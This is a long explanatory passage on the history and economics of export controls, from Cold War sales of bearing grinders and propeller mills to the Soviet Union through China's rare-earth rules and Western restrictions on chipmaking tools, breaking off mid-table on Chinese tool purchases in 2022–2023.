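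Missiles steer using gyroscopes and accelerometers, which sense turning and acceleration, and better bearings can make these instruments more accurate. In the late 1970s American officials concluded that new Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos, and critics blamed the grinders used to make bearings. Some American experts doubted the alarm, arguing that a nuclear attack was too uncertain for the Soviet Union to exploit such an advantage. The fear still helped justify new American missiles, including the MX and Trident II, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

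According to the CIA's 1982 report, the Soviet precision bearing industry lagged well behind the West's through the 1950s and into the 1960s, and buying grinders let it produce precision bearings in volume sooner than it otherwise could have. But a few machines, American or foreign, would have been enough to supply all the bearings the missile designers needed. The Soviet Union could probably even have made them on its own grinders by discarding an abnormally large share of the output.

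The timing also weakens the critics' case. The Soviet Union began flight-testing the SS-18 and SS-19, the missiles that caused most concern, in about 1973, too early for the grinders to have had much effect on their design. Bearings from the new machines might have gone into later versions. The sale probably saved Soviet industry time and money, but there is little reason to think that refusing it would have kept Soviet missiles inaccurate.

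### Mills for submarine propellers

The Toshiba-Kongsberg case involved more deception and teaching. In the early 1980s an American spy ring led by John Walker told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trading organization then looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. It reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki.

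Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981 and four smaller ones for $10.7 million in 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each of the first four stood two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller thirty feet across. Each had nine axes, meaning it could move or turn the cutter or the workpiece in nine ways. A machine that controls many axes at once can closely follow the large, twisted surface of a propeller blade and leave it smooth. Smoother, better-shaped blades disturb the water less and so make less noise.

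CoCom banned sales of milling machines with more than two axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad. It also disguised the 1983 machines as drilling machines. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computerized controllers and the propeller software, and told its government that the controllers were for less advanced machines.

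The buyers also got a great deal of help. The contracts covered spare parts and five years of service. Japanese and Norwegian engineers visited the Soviet Union six times to install the first four machines, and Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check them. By the standards of Bucy's panel, this was an active transfer. Western intelligence agencies seem to have noticed nothing until 1985. That year, by the Japanese account, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager wrote to CoCom after he failed to get paid for his silence.

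In a secret assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency and naval intelligence concluded that the Toshiba sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. They estimated that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on hunting submarines over the next fifteen to twenty years to offset that gain. A Pentagon source described the assessment in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*.

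Japanese experts answered that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before the first machine arrived. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, thought it highly unlikely that the machines had quieted the newest submarines. The Soviet Union had launched the first Akula-class submarine by mid-1984, but the machines were not fully tested until that autumn, according to Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's former Moscow manager. Kumagai also said that two of the machines went to a shipyard that built only surface ships. Soviet engineers had meanwhile muffled the submarines' engines and made their reactor cooling pumps quieter.

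Toshiba pointed out that its workers had seen French milling machines already in the Soviet Union. An American government source replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the submarines had become quiet only after the Japanese machines arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that by the time a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine in 1988, US authorities had made conflicting statements about whether the submarines became quieter before or after the Japanese machines arrived.

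King's College London found published estimates of the damage that ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. The machines probably came too late to quiet the submarines already in the water. But Polmar expected them to help the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and more cheaply in later years, much as the CIA thought the grinders had done for bearings.

The court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences. The convictions covered only later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. Trade penalties and public anger had more effect. Japan barred the company from selling to communist countries for a year, the parent company's two top executives resigned, and members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer. Other Japanese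 firms were frightened, and an official of a Japanese trade association told The Christian Science Monitor that hardly any machinery went from Japan to the Soviet Union in the second half of 1987.

### Putting a figure on the benefit

The Pentagon also tried to estimate the overall effect of export controls. It calculated that getting the forbidden technology would cut Soviet military costs by $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defense to keep up.

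A National Academies committee reviewed these figures for *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). Its chairman, Lew Allen, was a former Air Force chief of staff, and its members included a former defense secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency. William Finan, an economist working for the committee, estimated that all national-security controls, including those on computers and other products, directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, with 188,000 jobs lost.

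If the Pentagon's figure was also for one year, Finan's cost figure falls inside the range of the benefit, so the controls may or may not have been worth it. But the Pentagon's low and high estimates both assume that every dollar the Soviet military saved would force the United States to spend $14.60. If the United States had needed to spend only $5 for each dollar saved, the benefit would have been $2.5–5 billion, well below the cost. The committee doubted the Pentagon's estimates, and the Pentagon declined to supply the data behind them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, which described a draft of the study.

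The committee thought the West was five to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union. It expected the lead to last even if more Western technology got through, as long as the West kept innovating. It argued that strict American controls could help only when the United States was the only country with a technology, and such cases were becoming rarer. On a trip to Europe, the members repeatedly heard that companies were replacing American suppliers, partly because of the delays and partly because they no longer considered the United States reliable.

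Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary who had pushed for tighter controls, dismissed the committee as mostly business people with a financial interest. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of trade security, called the study sloppy. He said the former security officials had only been observers, in an interview among the press clippings in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Jewry (4)*, but the study lists them as full members.

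Perle had a point about the committee's interests, but the Pentagon also had an interest and would not show its evidence. The committee admitted that reliable figures on how well the controls worked were very hard to get. Its evidence about the size of the Western lead doesn't show whether they worked either, because the Soviet Union could have been five to ten years behind with or without them.

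### China as the seller

China now refuses to share some of its production technology with countries that once refused to sell it machines. Its strongest position is in rare earths, seventeen metals used in the magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. These metals are so chemically similar that separating them can take hundreds of repeated steps. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets.

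China's list of banned technology exports, updated in December 2023, covered know-how for extracting and separating rare earths, for turning them into metals and alloys, and for making some magnets. In July 2025 China began requiring licenses to export know-how for processing lithium and for making the cathodes of lithium iron phosphate batteries, the cheap type that Chinese firms dominate. Chinese firms kept selling enormous numbers of finished batteries.

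In October 2025 China went much further. It announced that it would require licenses for equipment used to process rare earths and make advanced batteries, and for the know-how needed to install, maintain, repair and upgrade rare-earth production lines. It also barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth projects without permission, much as Parliament had once tried to keep British craftsmen at home. A month later, as part of a trade truce with the United States, China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, when they were due to take effect again unless China extended the suspension. The truce did not cover the 2023 ban or the July 2025 license rule.

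China's rules against sharing rare-earth separation technology are too recent for anyone to measure their long-run effect, but they hurt less at first than its limits on finished materials. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks carmakers were running short of magnets, and Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week in May. The technology rules stopped no factories, because they work by making new plants elsewhere slower and more expensive to build.

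China does not have a monopoly on that technology. The Australian company Lynas separates rare earths in Malaysia, and Japanese and German firms make high-quality magnets. But China has more engineers with recent experience, makes the equipment in volume and has lower costs. Foreign producers can probably learn what they need, but they may not make a profit while Chinese materials are cheap. If China also restricts the materials, prices outside China rise and the new plants become easier to finance.

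### When a refusal holds

Refusing to sell equipment has little effect if someone else will sell the same thing. When the United States refused equipment for Soviet oceanographic survey ships, the Soviet Union installed other Western equipment instead. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from exporting compressors they were building under American licenses for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments objected, and the compressors went to the Soviet Union anyway.

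Controls work better when there are only a few suppliers, but the suppliers have to agree, and their governments have to check what leaves the country. In 1987 the US Commerce Department had 488 people working on export licenses, Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules, and Norway had six officials overseeing its licenses. Before the Toshiba case, the United States had overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up CoCom. Bucy's panel had wanted to stop sharing know-how with any CoCom member that let it leak. How hard to press allies is still in dispute, now over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress on chipmaking tools.

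The seller also has to control service. After the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales came to light, Norway ended support for the equipment already delivered, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from supplying parts or repairs to communist countries. By then the Soviet Union had owned the machines for several years. Kumagai recalled that Soviet technicians had watched the installers during the day and repeated the work at another site at night. A cutoff does more damage if it comes before the buyer's staff have learned to maintain the machine, or if the machine needs parts that only its maker can supply.

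An export control that nobody evades may still fail if an older machine can do the same job with more waste. Suppose a missile program needs 10,000 precision bearings a year, and an old grinder makes only one good bearing in twenty. The program has to grind 200,000 bearings and scrap 190,000, which a government that wants missiles can afford. A civilian industry that needs 10 million good bearings would have to grind 200 million, and could not sell its products at a competitive price. The same control can therefore hold back a country's civilian industry for years without depriving its armed forces of much.

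## Does denial build up the rival's own toolmakers? China's machine tools

A factory that cannot buy the best foreign machine has to buy a local one, and its order may help a local toolmaker learn to build a better one. Opponents of tool denial often make this point, a version of the infant-industry argument that Alexander Hamilton made for American manufacturing in 1791 and the economist Friedrich List made for German manufacturing in 1841. Both wanted governments to protect young industries with tariffs until they could compete. An embargo can protect a rival's industry in much the same way, although a foreign government imposes it.

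### How an embargo can help toolmakers learn

The argument runs as follows:

1. A government stops its firms from selling a machine to the rival country.
2. Factories there buy a local machine instead, though it is worse or costs more.
3. The local maker earns more money for research and hears about more faults.
4. As it builds more machines, its costs and faults fall, until it can compete without protection.

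*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Réka Juhász's finding that a trade blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French manufacturers to adopt mechanized cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry. But the blockade kept out British yarn while French spinners could still get spinning machines, so it protected the machines' users. Denying a rival machine tools instead protects its toolmakers, at the expense of the firms that use the tools.

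Economists describe the fourth step with a learning curve. In the simplest version, cost falls by a fixed share each time a maker's total output to date doubles. If it falls by 20%, the cost of the *n*th machine is

*c*(*n*) = *c*(1) × *n*^−0.32,

because 2^−0.32 is 0.8.

Suppose the world buys 3,000 lathes of some type each year, 1,000 of them in the rival country. A foreign firm has already made 16,000 and a local firm has made 1,000. If both are on the same learning curve, the local firm's lathe costs 2.4 times as much to make, and the firm sells only 100 a year. If foreign lathes are then denied to the rival country, the local firm gets all 1,000 sales there.

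| Years | Local cost as a multiple of foreign cost, no denial | With denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The local firm falls further behind without the denial, but catches up with it, quickly at first and then slowly. It never catches up completely, because the foreign firm still sells 2,000 lathes a year elsewhere. However long the denial lasts, the local lathe will cost at least 25% more than the foreign one, unless the local firm also exports or learns more from each lathe than the foreign firm does.

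Several things can prevent even this much progress. If ten local firms share the 1,000 sales and keep what they learn to themselves, each sells 100 a year, no more than the single firm sold before the denial. A local firm that depends on foreign bearings or controllers may be unable to build a better lathe, however many orders it has, if the seller refuses to supply those too. Factories with poor lathes make worse products, so they may lose customers and buy fewer lathes.

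The seller can also avoid creating a protected market for the rival's toolmakers by withholding only its newest machines. Factories then buy the previous generation of foreign machines, which may still be better than local ones. Sun (2025), on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports Chinese complaints of "generation gap blockades" on machine tools.

The infant-industry argument applies to finished chips as well as to machines. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) that banning sales of AI chips gives Chinese chip firms a bigger market and a stronger reason to innovate. But ITIF supported the ban on EUV machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." A ban on tools also gives Chinese toolmakers a bigger market, so ITIF's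 position makes sense only if Chinese firms learn to make tools much more slowly than they learn to make chips.

### Soviet machines and Soviet teachers

China's metalworking toolmakers have worked with foreign help, then without it, and then in competition with imports. In the 1950s the government chose eighteen key machine tool factories and gave each a specialty, such as lathes at Shenyang No. 1 and milling machines at Beijing No. 1. The factories relied heavily on Soviet designs. A Chinese export catalogue in CIA's *Chinese Communist Export Goods (Catalogues of Machines for Sale)* describes a turret lathe as "manufactured after the Soviet Model 1K36." A similar list in CIA's *Catalogs of Exports from Communist China* includes drills, grinders, planers and gear-cutting machines.

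The Soviet Union agreed to help China build 156 large industrial projects, of which 139 went ahead, about a fifth of them in machinery. It supplied equipment and blueprints, and sent experts to train Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians. In July 1960, after the two governments fell out, it withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. China was also largely cut off from Western technology until the 1970s.

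Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used the Soviet withdrawal to separate the value of machines from the value of teaching. They studied 304 steel plants in the Soviet program. By 1960, 98 had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and were using old Chinese equipment. Chance largely determined what each plant received. For example, China had planned three identical blast furnace plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the Taiyuan furnace before delivery, and the Soviet experts had to wait for their translators to learn Chinese, so they had time to train workers only in Baotou. An American who visited in the early 1960s found high-quality steel in Baotou, but in Tangshan, which had the same furnace, he found workers copying Soviet products "without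 thinking" and scrapping enormous amounts.

For about six years, plants that received machines but no training did better than plants that received neither. Their advantage then shrank, and after twenty years it was no longer statistically detectable. Plants that received both machines and training pulled about 20% ahead of the machines-only plants within twenty years, and about 50% ahead after forty. In the 1960s and 1970s, only the trained plants developed new ways of making steel and replaced their Soviet equipment with more modern machines. After China opened to trade, the trained plants relied much less on Western equipment and exported more high-quality steel.

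The machines-only plants had also lost their foreign supplier, so they had the same reason to innovate, but they did not. This is evidence that an embargo builds up local skills only where people already have enough know-how to respond. Since the withdrawal affected every plant, the comparison can't show whether Chinese industry as a whole would have learned faster if Soviet aid had continued. The plants studied were also steel plants, which use machines rather than make them. The figures come from a planned economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate output, though Giorcelli and Li relied on internal reports that industry peers had checked.

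China's toolmakers had almost complete protection from foreign competitors for nearly two decades, and they equipped much of Chinese industry with ordinary machines. Beijing No. 1 and Tsinghua University built an experimental numerically controlled (NC) milling machine in 1958, the same year as Makino in Japan. But by the late 1970s Japan was selling NC machines worldwide, while China made few reliable ones. Central planning, which had also held back Soviet toolmakers, must explain part of the difference, as must the Cultural Revolution, which closed universities for years.

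### Opening the market

After 1978 Chinese toolmakers licensed foreign designs, and foreign toolmakers later built factories in China. China's imports of metalworking machines rose from about $2 billion in 2000 to more than $13 billion in 2012. Factories that needed precision could now buy Japanese or German machines, so it was often foreign suppliers that learned from the most demanding customers. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, which did much of its iPhone frame production in China, worked with Japan's Fanuc to adapt aerospace machine tools for mass-producing the frames.

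China still became the world's largest producer of machine tools in 2009, mainly by making simple ones. In *Assembled for Failure* (2013), the consultancy InterChina found far too much capacity for low-end machines and too little for high-end ones. It blamed this partly on long neglect of components, and expected Chinese component makers to need another couple of decades to become competitive.

Shenyang Machine Tool, which combined three of the eighteen key factories, was the world's largest toolmaker by sales in 2011. It had bought a German toolmaker, Schiess, and developed its own computerized controller, the i5. It also rented machines to small workshops, and China Daily (2016) reported that some 80% of its i5 customers in the Pearl River Delta were renting, at about 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour. But the company had borrowed heavily, and in 2019 it went into a court-supervised reorganization.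 Dalian Machine Tool, another of the eighteen, began defaulting on its debts in 2016. A state-owned conglomerate, China General Technology, took over both.

*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, links bankruptcies in the industry to the loss of subsidies as local governments shifted attention to robots. The failures also reveal a weakness in the learning-curve argument. Shenyang had built more machines than almost any other firm, but a firm that has made 100,000 simple lathes has mostly learned how to make simple lathes cheaply. A machine that moves five axes at once needs better spindles, better software and ways to correct for heat, and a maker of simple lathes gets little practice in developing them.

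The government tried to fill this gap. In 2009 it began a national research project on high-end NC machines, and in 2015 its industrial roadmap set a target for Chinese firms to supply 80% of the domestic market for these machines by 2025.

### Where China's toolmakers stand

The Chinese industry has recovered from those failures. Its factories made a record €30 billion of machine tools in 2025, according to the German toolmakers' association VDW (*German machine tool industry leveling off*, 2026). That year China also overtook Germany as the largest exporter for the first time (Industrial Production, *German machine tool industry stabilizes*). Chinese trade figures, which seem to include cutting tools and accessories, put exports at $23.2 billion and imports at $10.3 billion (Jiemian, *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom*; the American trade association AMT,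 2026).

Chinese firms are much weaker in the most advanced machines. Blaugher and colleagues sort machines mainly by their number of axes.

| Type of machine | Chinese firms' share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|
| Low-end | 85% in 2018, now over 99% |
| Mid-range (three axes) | 63% in 2018 |
| High-end (four or more axes) | 8% in 2018, 16% in 2022 |

The high-end share doubled in four years, but it rose only two points a year, and at that pace it would take about three more decades to reach 80%. Blaugher and colleagues put the overall Chinese share at about a third, because Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens hold 69% of the market. Siemens makes controllers rather than machine tools, so this figure probably describes controllers. A machine that counts as Chinese may therefore have a Japanese or German controller. Foreign firms also hold about 90% of the Chinese market for high-end ball screws,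 the threaded shafts that position a machine's moving parts.

Competition in cheap machines has hurt profits. In 2024 Chinese makers' revenue from computer-controlled machines fell 5.2% and their profit fell 76.6%, leaving them less money for the research needed to make higher-end machines. Some of the exports also come from foreign-owned factories in China.

Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet, reports that European, Japanese and American makers still hold about 70% of the world's high-end machine tool market. Engineers at a car-parts supplier in Hubei told Jiemian that Chinese machines could do most of their daily work but that they still used imported brands for key equipment.

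### Denial or open trade

Most of China's growth as a toolmaker came while its factories could buy foreign machines. The exceptions are in markets that foreign sellers had to leave. Because of forced labor, the United States restricted dealings with companies in Xinjiang, where China grows most of its cotton. Chinese-made cotton pickers now dominate the domestic market, which Blaugher and colleagues attribute largely to the lack of access to foreign brands. But China had a very large market for cotton pickers, and a picker doesn't need the precision of a five-axis milling machine. In farm machinery as a whole, foreign brands are still on sale and hold about 80% of the high-end market.

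Embargoes on other countries have helped Chinese toolmakers too. When many European firms stopped selling to Russia in 2022, China became Russia's main supplier of machine tools, and Chinese sales there more than doubled the next year. From January 2023 to July 2024, China supplied 62% of the computer-controlled machines Russia imported, though some came from the Chinese subsidiaries of European firms.

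High-end machines are a harder case because they are only partly restricted. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, covers the most accurate five-axis machines, but each member decides which licenses to grant. Civilian factories in China have usually been able to buy these machines, while aerospace and military factories have had more trouble. This has helped Kede, a Dalian company that makes five-axis machines and its own controllers, and has sold many of the machines to aerospace firms. An embargo on a few customers can therefore give a local toolmaker its first demanding buyers while the rest of the country's industry keeps using imports.

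Fear of a wider embargo has also led Beijing to give its toolmakers some protection. All About Industries' *China beats Germany in machine tool exports* reports that manufacturers face increasing pressure to buy Chinese machines once comparable ones exist. Chinese toolmakers also benefit from strong demand at home. China made 16.6 million electric vehicles in 2025, 29% more than the year before. Their makers use high-strength steel to save weight, which creates demand for five-axis laser cutters from firms such as Wuhan Huagong Laser. This demand would probably have existed without foreign restrictions, so we can't credit an embargo with all the progress Chinese toolmakers made after 2018.

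### What restrictions did to Chinese firms

Economists have tried to measure the effect of American restrictions by comparing affected Chinese firms with similar unaffected ones. The best comparison comes from a 2007 US rule that required licenses for certain goods that might go to the Chinese military. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. Fifteen of the remaining 59 were machine tools, including lathes, machining centers and grinders. Liu and colleagues followed about 10,000 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2013 and compared importers of goods on the final list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

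Compared with the other group, importers of listed goods bought about 90% less of them from the United States and 55% less from all countries, so other foreign sellers did not fully replace the American ones. The importers' spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, while their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. They also applied for more patents in unrelated fields, so they were not just trying to replace the missing goods.

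Their Chinese suppliers came closer to what the infant-industry argument predicts. Among 1,321 makers of the listed types of goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled relative to a comparison group, while other applications hardly changed. But they started from a very low base. About one supplier in fifty applied for such a patent in a typical year before the rule, and about one in fifteen did afterwards. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available, and assumed the same firms had been suppliers since 2000. Firms that tried to replace American goods and failed before 2014 would be missing, which could make the response look more successful than it was.

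The results for the importers also vary with the method. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and past research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. With a third method, the increase in R&D spending was significant but the increase in total patents was not. Officials chose which goods to drop partly based on whether China could get them elsewhere, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

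Since 2018 the United States has relied more on its Entity List of foreign organizations, to which exporters need a license to ship American goods and technology. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. After listing, the listed firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. The decline came mainly from firms that had worked with American inventors. Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to the listed firms' fields applied for slightly more patents, much as suppliers did in Liu and colleagues' study, but firms in fields that use technology from the listed firms' fields applied for fewer.

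The 2007 rule and the Entity List may have had different effects because the rule cut off particular goods, for which firms could find or make substitutes. Listing a firm also disrupted its work with American engineers, whose know-how is hard to replace with a local product. Giorcelli and Li's evidence on steel plants is consistent with this. The Entity List also restricted some of China's strongest technology firms, whose research may have depended more on foreign partners.

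Other studies of the Entity List found that it increased R&D. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimated that listing raised firms' R&D intensity, their research spending relative to their size, by 16.58% in the following year but brought little or no benefit to their innovation output. Zhang et al. (2025) found that patents and R&D rose among firms on the Chinese stock market between 2017 and 2022.

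Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used similar data for 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D. Because the United States tends to list productive, heavily subsidized firms, which might have raised their research spending anyway, they compared each listed firm with a similar unlisted one. Listed firms' total assets fell by about 6%. With unchanged research spending, that would raise the ratio of research to assets by only about 6%, which would not explain all of a 16.58% increase. Government subsidies to the listed firms rose by about 23%, which may have kept their research going.

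The effect on the firms' business may be much larger. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied 149 listed firms, including private ones, through 2024. They estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect measures of whether a firm would survive. They included only firms with at least three years of data after listing, so any that closed quickly would be missing. A firm that shrinks this much buys fewer machines, which weakens the second step of the infant-industry argument unless other firms take over its business.

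Losing foreign customers can reduce innovation as well. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs applied for fewer patents. The tariffs made it harder for those firms to sell to Americans but left them free to buy American machines. Japan's toolmakers had learned a great deal from American buyers, so a country facing both tool denial and tariffs may learn more slowly than one facing tool denial alone.

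Patents are also a doubtful measure of what a toolmaker has learned. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese patents had become narrower and less innovative over time, and that the role of foreign knowledge in them had declined sharply. A firm can apply for more patents to win a subsidy without making a better machine. Patent counts also miss the tacit knowledge that buyers of high-end machines pay for, such as how to assemble a spindle so that it stays accurate after a year of heavy use.

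## Chipmaking tools: what China was denied and what it can now make

Chinese firms learned to build ordinary machine tools while Chinese factories could still buy foreign ones. Chipmaking tools are much harder to build, and since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have refused China a growing number of them, starting with EUV lithography machines. Chinese chipmakers have responded by buying tools ahead of each new rule and by using older immersion DUV machines for some of the patterning that EUV machines would do.

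### How a fab prints a circuit

A fab builds a chip in layers on a disk of silicon called a wafer. Most layers go through much the same cycle:

1. A deposition machine lays a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator, over the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with resist, a chemical that changes where light hits it.
3. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a plate called a mask.
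4. A liquid washes away the resist that the light has changed.
5. An etching machine cuts away the film wherever resist no longer covers it. The fab then cleans off the remaining resist.

The lithography machine limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line it can print in a dense pattern with one exposure is

line width = *k* × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k* depends on the resist, the mask and the fab's skill, but it cannot go below 0.25. Immersion machines gather a wider cone by putting a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. EUV machines use a much shorter wavelength. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so these machines need mirrors instead of lenses.

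| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Theoretical limit | Limit in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | about 65 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | about 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | about 13 nm |

Names such as "7 nm" are labels for generations of chips, not measurements. The most closely spaced wires in a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide, with gaps about as wide. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but an immersion machine cannot.

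### Several exposures instead of one

Fabs get around this limit by printing a layer in parts, which engineers call multi-patterning. In the simplest version, every second line goes on one mask and the remaining lines go on another. The fab prints and etches the first set, then prints the second set in the gaps. The two sets have to line up almost perfectly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives the alignment error of ASML's best immersion machines as 2.5 nm. If the finished lines should be 20 nm apart, an error of that size leaves 17.5 nm on one side of a line and 22.5 nm on the other.

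Another method avoids much of the alignment problem. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, deposits a film over them, and etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the ridges' sides. It then removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls per ridge. Repeating the process gives four walls per ridge. The method works only for regular patterns of lines, and the fab needs further exposures to cut the lines to length.

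This second method relies mainly on deposition and etching. A country that cannot buy EUV machines therefore needs more deposition and etching machines, which are among the tools Chinese firms make best.

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), who want tighter controls, estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many immersion-machine hours on each wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has EUV machines. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and in the dozen or so most critical layers an immersion machine has to make two, three or four exposures where an EUV machine makes one. An immersion machine that never stopped could make about 2.4 million exposures a year, so it could finish a four-exposure layer on at most 600,000 wafers.

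Extra steps also ruin more chips. If fatal flaws fall at random, the yield, or share of chips without any, is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of fatal flaws per unit of area. With 0.1 fatal flaws per square centimeter, a large chip of 6 square centimeters has a yield of 55%. If the extra steps double the number of flaws, the yield drops to 30%.

China's most advanced contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes 5 nm chips this way. AEI cites estimates that its process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. If that extra cost applies to each wafer, and a competitor with EUV machines gets a yield of 60%, each working SMIC chip costs more than four times as much as the competitor's. SMIC and its main customer, the Chinese electronics company Huawei, have been willing to bear such costs.

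### A proposal to withhold tools and sell chips

In 2020 Khan and Flynn proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop exporting tools that could make chips of 45 nm and below. Chinese chipmakers then had 15.2% of the world's fab capacity, but only 3% when advanced chips were given more weight, because much of their capacity made old types of chip. Khan and Flynn estimated that as China's existing tools for 45 nm and below gradually wore out, its share of world capacity would fall to 10.6%, or 0.2% with the same weighting.

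China would therefore lose about 30% of its capacity but 93% of its quality-adjusted capacity. The 0.2% is what would remain if all of China's more advanced production closed. It is not an estimate of how long that would take or how likely it is.

The calculation assumed that China could not replace the tools itself. Khan and Flynn estimated that China made about 2% of the world's chipmaking tools, and only a few of the dozens of types a fab needs. They thought that China lacked experienced engineers and that its central planning would waste money. One state fund had invested $12.7 billion by 2017, with 65% going to fabs and only 8% to makers of tools and materials.

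Khan and Flynn still wanted to sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, though not to its armed forces or for surveillance. Refusing all chips would give Chinese fabs customers who couldn't buy elsewhere, which is the infant-industry effect again. They also expected foreign toolmakers to lose little in the long run, because the world would buy the same number of chips and the fabs making them would still need tools. As of 2019, 94 companies had or planned fabs for chips of 180 nm or below, but only three did for 5 nm, so they expected TSMC, Samsung and Intel to take over China's lost business.

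### What governments refused, and when

Governments tightened the rules in steps instead.

| Date | New restriction | What China could still get |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Under American pressure, the Dutch government cancels the license for selling EUV machines to SMIC | All DUV machines |
| December 2020 | The United States puts SMIC on its Entity List and restricts tools "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below | Tools that also serve older chips |
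| October 2022 | The United States requires licenses for many tools going to advanced fabs and bars US persons from helping those fabs | Dutch and Japanese tools |
| July to October 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands require licenses for their advanced tools, and the United States restricts more immersion machines bound for advanced fabs | Older immersion machines for fabs that make older chips |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its own licensing to more immersion machines | Maintenance by Dutch and Japanese firms |
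| December 2024 | The United States restricts more types of tool, and software that adapts DUV machines for multi-patterning | Maintenance by Dutch and Japanese firms |

According to ChinaTalk's 2026 article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States had not substantively updated these controls since then. The Commerce Department did extend the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed firms in September 2025, but suspended the change that November as part of the trade truce with China.

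The rules had a weakness that Khan and Flynn's proposal would have avoided. American policy since at least 2002 had been to keep advanced tools from China while selling it older ones, as Gregory Allen recounts in his CSIS paper. This policy relied on older tools making only older chips. But an immersion machine that prints a 28 nm chip with single exposures can also make a 7 nm chip with repeated ones, and SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022.

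Many of the restrictions also depended on which firm was buying and what it said it would make. Fedasiuk and Torres propose judging lithography machines by measurable features, such as wavelength, aperture and alignment accuracy, and denying capable ones to every buyer in China. Fred Bucy's panel gave officials much the same advice in 1976, telling them to judge a product by what it let the user do. But such a rule would also stop sales to fabs that really do make older chips.

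### Buying ahead of the rules

The Dutch, Japanese and American governments informally agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, but the Netherlands did not complete its main lithography controls until September 2024. In the meantime, Chinese firms bought as much as they could. The table combines spending figures from the trade association SEMI with ASML's reported sales.

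| Year | Spending on chipmaking tools in China | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | $37 billion | 29% |
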